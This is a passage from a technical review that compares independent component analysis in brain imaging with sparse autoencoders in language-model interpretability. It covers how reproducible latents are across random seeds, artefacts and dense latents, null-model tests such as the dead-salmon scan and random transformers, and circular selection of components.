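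These comparisons use spatial maps because the time courses of people at rest have little in common. ICASSO, when applied to spatial ICA, also correlates maps. Most cross-seed studies of SAEs instead compare decoder vectors, the counterpart of time courses. This works for two SAEs trained on the same layer, but it wouldn't work for SAEs trained on different language models, whose activation coordinates don't correspond. A researcher could still compare which tokens the latents fire on.

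### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

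By this rule, two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE will probably lack some interpretable latents that would appear in an SAE trained with another seed.

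In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. About 52%, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

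An average reappearance rate of 75% also means that two of these SAEs share about 75% of their latents, so the figure can reasonably be compared with Paulo and Belrose's.

| | Paulo and Belrose, Llama | Paulo and Belrose, Pythia | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Latents | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
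| Share of latents matched | 30% | 42% | About 75% |

One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a match, but they got almost the same set of matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which forces one-to-one pairs. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice made almost no difference. Requiring the encoder vectors to match is stricter, but neither group reports how many latents this requirement excludes.

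Dictionary size probably matters more. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction fell as they added latents, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 SAEs. The language model may matter too, but we can't separate its effect from that of dictionary size in the Llama result. The difference in training time should have narrowed the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement, and they trained their Pythia SAEs on eight billion tokens, compared with one billion for GPT-2.

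Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less than smaller ones. If SAEs drew latents at random from a fixed list of features, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would cover more of the list. Larger dictionaries may draw on a much longer list of rare features, or they may split the same features in different ways.

Both groups found that top-k SAEs were less reproducible than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. At about 60 active latents per token, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of the L1 SAE's latents as stable and 0.3% as unstable. But the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance in activations, compared with 89% for top-k. JumpReLU had a better trade-off than top-k, with 62% of its latents stable, 3% unstable and 88% of the variance explained.

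But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues (2025) found top-k SAEs more consistent than standard ones. Differences in the number of dead latents, which never fire, may explain part of the conflict. Training probably moves a dead latent very little from its random starting direction, so it would rarely match a latent in another SAE.

### Different axes in the same space

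A latent can fail to reappear even if another SAE represents the same information. Suppose one SAE learns four perpendicular decoder vectors of length one, e₁ to e₄, and another learns

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2, (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/2,

(e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/2, (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/2.

These are also perpendicular and have length one. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of the original vectors, so a threshold of 0.7 gives no matches, even though the two sets span the same four-dimensional space. Sparsity would normally favour one set, but it can't if activity in that space is equally sparse along both sets of axes. ICA has the same problem with Gaussian sources.

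Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-2. They first checked how much the unstable latents matter by removing latents of each kind. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable latents therefore carry most of the information the SAE captures.

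The unstable latents nevertheless occupied similar regions in different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable decoder vectors, and these directions also accounted well for the unstable vectors of other SAEs. The large size of the regions weakens this evidence. The unstable vectors used 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of a typical random vector.

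In a more convincing test, they trained a simple classifier on one SAE's decoder vectors to recognise unstable latents, then applied it to other SAEs. It worked nearly as well on those as on the original, so unstable latents must point in distinctive directions that are consistent across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that the proposed mechanism can make latents unstable. They created artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Top-k SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. Some may be badly trained, and more training did reduce the unstable fraction, although it levelled off at about 8%.

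### Making SAEs agree

One remedy is to combine many runs, as ICASSO does. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They initialized a new SAE with these and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. This is a useful way to build a more reproducible dictionary, but the latents were chosen because they recurred, so their recurrence isn't additional evidence that they match the model's features. In a related experiment, further training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

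Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the SAE itself by requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. Ignoring the bias, encoding c times a latent's decoder vector then gives that latent a value of c. Ordinary training doesn't constrain this product, and for many latents it ends up near zero. On Gemma-2-2B, top-k SAEs with 65,000 latents agreed better across seeds with the constraint, and the difference appeared early in training. The constraint also nearly eliminated dead latents, which may account for some of the improvement.

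The same paper describes a more direct method by Marks and colleagues (2024), who trained two SAEs together and penalised them for differing. This doubles the compute needed for training, and agreement between the two SAEs is no longer an independent check because the training objective rewards it.

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs as another remedy. The k-means algorithm first finds a set of typical activation vectors. Each decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version allows small deviations from this average. Fel and colleagues reported that independently trained archetypal SAEs learned similar dictionaries.

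Brzozowski and Chung show in *Ablating Archetypes* that this agreement came from the starting point. Every run used the same k-means vectors as its initial decoder, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they trained pairs of SAEs on image activations and on Pythia-160M. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched decoder vectors, where lower means more similar.

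| SAE | Initial decoder | Images | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared k-means vectors | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary top-k | Shared k-means vectors | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed better than the archetypal one, so the constraint wasn't needed. In a separate experiment on Pythia, archetypal SAEs had different random starts. Their distance, now measured to the nearest decoder vector, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance for ordinary SAEs fell to about 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, so archetypal SAEs might still help elsewhere.

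Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that start far apart converge. Only stabilisation shows that the data lead the runs to a common solution. They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when the average activation is large. For Pythia, the mean similarity between different k-means vectors was 0.36 before they subtracted the average activation and almost zero afterwards.

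Researchers can easily overlook that SAEs share a random seed. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the DeepMind team, and they suspect the shared seed helped another group match latents between adjacent layers.

### What stability is evidence for

Principal component analysis gives the same answer every time it is run on the same data, but this doesn't prove that its components are units of the brain. An algorithm can be reproducible because its assumptions allow only one answer, even if those assumptions are false. The same could be true of L1 SAEs, which are the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. If merging "animal" and "dog" into one latent gives the lowest loss, good training should find the merged latent from any seed. Absorption and splitting could recur for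 the same reason.

A latent that recurs across independent starts is very unlikely to be a fluke of one run. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 16,384 other random vectors would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16, well below the 0.7 threshold. A recurring latent could still be an artefact of the text or the training objective.

Failure to recur is also ambiguous, because the latent may be noise, a real feature that other seeds missed, or one of many possible axes for a space that every seed finds. In the last case, a researcher can reasonably claim that the model uses the space but shouldn't treat the individual latent as a unit. Whether interventions on different SAEs point to the same part of the model is a separate question.

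Brain-imaging papers often report whether components recur across repeated runs. *Sequential fear generalization and network connectivity in trauma exposed humans* describes 50 runs of Infomax from random starts, with an I_q for each component. *The human vestibular cortex* describes 30 runs and a correlation cutoff of 0.5 for matching components. The cutoff is a convention, so readers need to know both its value and the measure of similarity.

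By the same standard, researchers who draw conclusions from particular SAE latents should report how often each one recurs, because an average over the whole dictionary could hide that a latent of interest appeared in only one SAE. They should also report how many SAEs they trained, whether they varied the initial weights or the order of the data, and whether they matched latents by encoder vectors, decoder vectors or activations. If they claim that a subspace recurs, they should compare its overlap across SAEs with the overlap between random subspaces of the same size.

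Repeating the analysis needn't take much compute for small models. Brzozowski and Chung trained each of their aligned SAEs on 50 million tokens in about 13 minutes on a single GPU. Hyvärinen suggests in *ISCTEST*, a software package for testing ICA components, splitting a dataset in two, running ICA on each half and checking which components match more closely than chance would predict. Researchers could train SAEs the same way, on separate halves of the text and from different random seeds, which would test whether features recur when both the data and the seed change.

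## Artefactual components and components found where nothing was learned

A component can recur every time an analysis is repeated and still be an artefact, like the one from a digital watch in Himberg and Hyvärinen's recording. Researchers use "artefact" for three different problems, and a check that detects one can miss the others.

An unwanted signal has a real source, such as head movement, that changed the measurements, and ICA correctly separated it from the rest. Method-made structure comes from the analysis, which would have returned similar components even from a system without the claimed structure. An example is the merged "dog" latent that a sparsity penalty favours. A chance finding is a coincidence that results from making thousands of comparisons. It should vanish in new data, whereas unwanted signals and method-made structure usually reappear.

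### Recognising noise in brain scans

Neuroscientists know most about unwanted signals. *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* (Griffanti, Douaud and colleagues, 2017) is a guide to sorting components by eye. Analysts look at each component's spatial map, time course and power spectrum (the strength of its fluctuations at each frequency).

| What to look at | Typical of brain activity | Typical of noise |
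|---|---|---|
| Shape of the map | A few large clusters | Many small, scattered clusters |
| Tissue | Peaks in grey matter | Peaks in white matter, fluid or blood vessels |
| Edge of the brain | Little overlap | A ring or crescent along the edge |
| Scanner geometry | No relation | Stripes, or clusters in every other slice |
| Time course | Fairly regular oscillation | Sudden jumps |
| Frequency | A strong peak between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz | Mostly high, very low or spread over all frequencies |

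Each sign has a physical explanation. When a head moves, voxels at the edge of the brain switch between tissue and its surroundings, so the signal changes most there. Many scanners record alternate slices before the rest, so a quick movement can leave a pattern in every other slice. Analysts can also compare jumps in a time course with the head positions that the software estimates when it aligns the images.

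A component's frequency can be misleading about its source, because a typical scanner records the whole brain only once every two or three seconds. Suppose a heart beats 1.05 times a second and the scanner takes an image every two seconds. The heart completes 2.1 beats between images, so each image records it a tenth of a beat later in its cycle than the last. The recording then shows a slow wave that repeats every 20 seconds, a frequency of 0.05 Hz, which is in the middle of the range typical of brain activity. The heartbeat can still be identified if the component's map follows the arteries, and faster scanning reduces the problem.

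When a component shows signs of both signal and noise, Griffanti and colleagues keep it, following the rule "innocent until proven guilty", because losing signal harms many analyses more than leaving in some noise. The raters in *A manually denoised audio-visual movie watching fMRI dataset for the studyforrest project* had seven categories of artefact and a separate one, "unknown signal", for components that looked like neither typical brain activity nor a clear artefact.

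### How well classifiers detect noise

Sorting components by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. The program FIX computes more than 180 properties of each component and learns from hand-labelled examples how to weigh them. *ICA-AROMA* (2015) describes a simpler program that detects only head movement and needs no retraining for new datasets. According to *The optimized combination of aCompCor and ICA-AROMA*, it uses four properties of a component: whether it lies at the edge of the brain, whether it lies in fluid, whether it contains high frequencies, and whether it follows the estimated head movements.

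Wang and Li list published accuracies for FIX of 95% on standard scans and 98% on faster ones. These figures depend heavily on whether the training scans resemble the new ones. *Impact of automated ICA-based denoising of fMRI data in acute stroke patients* (Carone, Licenik and colleagues, 2017) tests FIX on 20 people who had recently had a stroke. It uses both the standard version, trained on healthy volunteers, and a version trained on patients other than the one being tested. *Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis* reports a similar test on 15 infants. The threshold in the table controls how readily FIX labels a component as noise.

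| Scans | Training scans | Signal components kept | Noise components caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke patients, threshold 10 | Healthy volunteers | 100% | 4% |
| Stroke patients, threshold 20 | Healthy volunteers | 77% | 66% |
| Stroke patients, threshold 20 | Other stroke patients | 92% | 87% |
| Infants (medians) | Other infants | 100% | 95% |

A single accuracy figure would hide much of this. The stroke scans had about 54 components each, of which raters judged only eight to be signal, so a program that labelled every component noise would be right 85% of the time. That program would score 25% on FIX's own accuracy measure, which weights the share of signal kept three times as heavily as the share of noise caught, while a program that removed nothing would score 75%.

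These percentages measure agreement with human raters, who are imperfect. Carone and colleagues' two raters agreed on about 95% of components. Another classifier in Wang and Li's list had a published accuracy of 99.7%, but a later group measured its sensitivity on individual scans at 52%.

The simpler program, ICA-AROMA, is not always the safer choice. In the stroke data, both ICA-AROMA and the retrained FIX made brain networks more reproducible, but only FIX made them stand out more clearly from the background. *Denoising task-related fMRI* compares the two programs on 101 scans. When the volunteers felt painful heat, FIX preserved more signal than ICA-AROMA and removed only slightly less noise.

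Whether a component counts as noise also depends on the research question. Most researchers want to discard components that reflect blood supply rather than nerve cell activity. *A novel approach for assessing hypoperfusion in stroke* uses ICA to find brain tissue with a poor blood supply, so those components are the signal in that study.

ICA can separate a heartbeat from a brain network, but researchers need outside information to tell which is which. They already knew where arteries run, how fast hearts beat and how scanners record slices, and some also measure sources of artefact directly. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes extracting 20,389 components from three people's scans and correlating each one with physiological measurements and head movement.

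### What counts as noise in a language model

SAE researchers have no comparable account of noise. In one respect they have less need for one, because a computer can read activations exactly, without the noise that heartbeats and scanners add to neuroimaging data. Whatever an SAE finds must therefore come from the text, the language model or the SAE itself.

A latent can still track something a researcher would prefer to set aside. Token position is the closest counterpart of head movement, because the researcher knows it exactly and can correlate it with every latent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two most frequently active latents in each of several SAEs for GPT-2 Small tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier. A third responded to the first token. A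 reader who saw only the strongest examples of the latent that fires more strongly later in the text might easily label it "concluding remarks".

But a language model needs information about position, for example to predict when a sentence will end. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents in Gemma 2 2B that tracked the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. The latents that tracked paragraphs didn't respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to track real changes of paragraph. Checking whether latents track position or formatting is therefore a good way to catch wrong labels, but finding that they do isn't a good reason to delete them.

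Dead latents are a clearer case, because they result from training and correspond to nothing the model does on the text tested. They are easy to find and remove. Korznikov and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, about 0.1% of the latents in their ordinary SAEs.

### Are very frequent latents noise?

The hardest case is dense latents, which Sun and colleagues define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. SAEs are meant to produce latents that rarely fire, and dense ones are often difficult to describe, so some researchers have added training penalties to remove them.

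Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' vectors from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

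Something in those directions must therefore lead SAEs to learn dense latents, but it need not be a dense feature of the model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are blurred combinations of many sparse features. Removing the direction of such a latent would also remove part of those features, so the experiment could give the same result.

Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* treats these pairs as a probable failure of optimisation, in which one latent cancels unwanted activity in the other. Sun and colleagues think each pair represents a single line, with one latent for each direction, because an SAE's activations can't be negative. They found that the encoder vectors are nearly opposite as well. This favours their explanation, because latents with opposite encoders tend to fire on different tokens,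 and one latent can cancel another only when both fire on the same token.

Better evidence comes from what individual dense latents do. Some lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts but can still affect its confidence, because the model rescales its activations by their overall size before making a prediction. A large value in one of these directions shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction shared by one pair of these latents, Gemma's predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the latents act through rescaling. Other latents of this type had little effect on confidence, so their function remains unknown.

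In the same late layer, 21 of the dense latents, about a fifth, each raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that start with the same letter. For one of these latents, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R.

Dense latents in the middle layers seem to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair while Gemma continued a text, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judging model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A researcher who looked for one fixed meaning could wrongly dismiss such a latent as noise.

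Two results from 2026 also suggest that frequent activity is not in itself a bad sign. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired more often than unstable ones, and SAEs recovered the most common features best in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test. But most of these latents and features were far below the 10% threshold, so the results are weak evidence about dense latents.

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper is too sweeping, because by their own count they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Even where a group of dense latents covers the right subspace, the individual latents may not match the model's own features. It would make sense to keep dense latents until there is evidence against them, as Griffanti and colleagues do with doubtful brain components.

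### A dead salmon and the problem of chance

The best-known warning about chance findings in brain imaging began as a 2009 poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. The journal version, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that they put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and periods of rest.

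With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, Bennett and colleagues found a small active region in the dead salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 should pass p < 0.001 by chance even if nothing is happening. When they applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the corrected thresholds from 5% to 25%.

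The experiment showed that a strict threshold for each voxel, together with a minimum cluster size, doesn't reliably prevent false findings. The standard corrections did remove them, so the result doesn't mean that fMRI finds brain activity everywhere. Many researchers already knew about these corrections. About three quarters of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used one, though only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session did. The study has no direct bearing on ICA, because Bennett and colleagues tested voxels one at a time and didn't decompose the scan into components.

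A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a latent that matches some concept faces the same problem. With 70,000 latents, about 70 should pass p < 0.001 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) closely imitates the salmon scan using a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Without correction for multiple comparisons, some correlations passed p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers don't expect these correlations to survive correction.

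They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, on each layer of the random network. It predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove a result like this if it reflects real information. A random network still receives the words of the review, and words such as "awful" indicate sentiment even without training.

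### SAEs on untrained language models

The same issue affects SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Weights | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned, always the same for a given token |
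| Random except embeddings | Random | Learned, always the same for a given token |
| Fully random | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, always the same for a given token |
| Untrained | As they were before training began | Random, always the same for a given token |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and computed auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to identify the tokens that activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Several other common measures, including how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, also differed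 much less between the trained and random versions than between either version and the noise control.

Scores stayed high for the fully random version, which had no learned weights but kept a stable link between each token and its vector. They collapsed for the noise control, where the weights were learned but that link was missing. The high scores therefore don't mean that SAEs invent interpretable latents from nothing. A random network can pass on enough information about its input for an SAE to find a latent that fires only on "serendipitous", say, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of language, or even add to it, but they leave the mechanism open.

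Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, which did distinguish the trained model from the random ones. In the trained model, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract things. In the random models, it did not increase with depth and was generally lower, meaning that their latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

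Two models can therefore have the same average score even when their latents differ greatly. Suppose every latent in a random model detects a single word and scores 0.9. In a trained model, half the latents detect single words and half detect abstract ideas, and all of them also score 0.9. The averages are equal, although half of the trained model's latents have no counterpart in the random one. Heap and colleagues' result rules out using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found learned features, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is an artefact.

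The tie may not hold for every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts, unlike many words, needn't be rare. A random network might then have less sparse structure in its input to pass on.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models and randomised parts of the SAE instead, which tests more directly whether the method itself creates structure. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of restriction.

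- A frozen decoder keeps its random vectors throughout training, so only the rest of the SAE can learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder fixes the random directions that determine when latents fire, leaving the SAE to learn the activation thresholds and the decoder.

In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs score 0.87 on auto-interpretability and fully trained SAEs score 0.90. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. On this test the restricted SAEs score 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. Here the restricted SAEs score 0.73 and the fully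 trained ones 0.72.

These figures come from more than one restricted SAE. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma and one SAE design, BatchTopK, with 73,728 latents and a target of 160 active per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
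| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE matches the fully trained one on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across layers, models and designs, with three seeds per SAE. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for editing. Full training therefore usually helps, but it improves the scores that researchers cite as evidence of meaningful latents by surprisingly little.

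The restricted SAEs are also less random than their names suggest. The frozen decoder in the table uses vectors drawn to match the covariance of real activations. A vector in the soft-frozen decoder can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random vector. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it can still lean strongly towards that feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the largest possible learned part fell from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This freedom to learn explains some of the soft-frozen decoder's success, but probably not most of it.

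Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to learn, so it can pick out real structure in Gemma's activations. The frozen encoder is therefore a better baseline for these two measures, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above guessing, partly because the test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and a large enough search will usually find something, as in the salmon scan.

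Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, which is fair. Their experiments show that a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an SAE has learned the model's features. There would be better evidence for a new design if it clearly beat all three restricted versions.

### Which comparison answers which claim

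A null model lacks the structure that a researcher claims to have found, so running the same analysis on it shows what the method returns without that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher first computes a score T on the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and count how many random networks score at least T. The p-value is

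p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

In the first task, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. In the second task, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised networks. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the tokens.

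The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the randomised networks kept the learned token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. This supports the claim that later layers contribute to the representation of place, although much of the information was already in the embeddings.

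The same test could work for SAEs, but the null model has to match the claim.

| Claim about a latent | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Its match with a concept isn't a coincidence | Shuffle the concept labels among the texts and search the dictionary again |
| It reflects something the language model learned | Randomise all the model's weights and train a new SAE |
| It reflects processing beyond the token embeddings | Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings, then train a new SAE |
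| The SAE had to learn when it should fire | Freeze a random encoder |
| The SAE had to learn its direction | Freeze a random decoder |
| The language model uses it | Remove it and compare the effect with removing other latents |

A researcher who chose the latent because it scored best should compare it with the best latent from each null run. Comparing it with the average latent would repeat the salmon error, because the best of 70,000 scores will be high even if none of the latents means anything.

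Some null models are useless for certain methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests random rotations of the activations as one null model. A rotation mixes the neurons together, so it can test a claim about individual neurons. But an SAE can achieve exactly the same loss on the rotated activations by rotating its encoder and decoder to match, so its scores should hardly change whether or not its latents are real.

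If a latent fails to beat a null model, that shows only that training wasn't needed to produce it. A trained network may still use a latent for the word "serendipitous", for example, even if the latent also appears in a random network. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene, as Sun and colleagues did when they compared the effects of their confidence-related latents with those of 50 randomly chosen ones.

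## Circular selection and labelling of components

Neither ICA nor an SAE names what it finds. ICA returns numbered maps and an SAE returns numbered latents, so researchers have to choose which ones to study and decide what they represent. They can make four different errors in doing so:

- choosing a component because it shows an effect, then measuring or testing that effect on the same data;
- searching many components for the best match with a concept, then judging the winner as if it had been the only candidate;
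- naming a component after something it resembles, then treating the name as a finding;
- seeing a component active and concluding that whatever it is named after must be happening, which neuroscientists call reverse inference.

One study can have all four problems, but they need different remedies. Testing on new data will usually show when an effect came from selection or a long search. It won't necessarily show that a component is mislabelled, because the component can resemble the same misleading template in every new scan.

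### Selecting and testing on the same data

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. They demonstrated the problem on scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged, in one task, whether each object was animate and, in the other, whether it was pleasant. The aim was to learn whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, reveals the object's category and the task. They used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both category and task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

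The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. The researchers had used the even-numbered runs to help select the voxels, so voxels whose noise happened to agree between odd and even runs were more likely to be selected. When the researchers excluded the test runs from the selection, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the category about 75% of the time but could no longer identify the task. Anyone who chooses latents using a whole labelled dataset, then splits it to train and test a classifier, makes the same mistake.

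Selection can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region of 100 voxels that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Voxels were more likely to pass if noise had raised their response in A, so the selected region seemed to respond more to A than to B. At p < 0.05, a valid test should find a false difference between A and B in about 5 of 100 simulations, but testing the selected region found one in 20. Correcting for multiple comparisons, which removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, therefore doesn't prevent this error.

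Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found that 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim.

### The dispute over inflated correlations

The best-known argument about circularity concerned studies of personality and emotion. In one of them, activity in part of the brain correlated at 0.88 with the distress that 13 people reported after a game in which others rejected them. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such figures were too high to be credible. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation one can expect to observe:

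r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B).

Reliability here is roughly how well a measure correlates with itself on a second occasion. Vul and colleagues estimated it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if personality and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between their measurements would be only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

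Vul et al. (2009) found 55 articles reporting correlations between brain activity and measures of emotion, personality or social cognition, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the measure, then reported the correlation from the same data.

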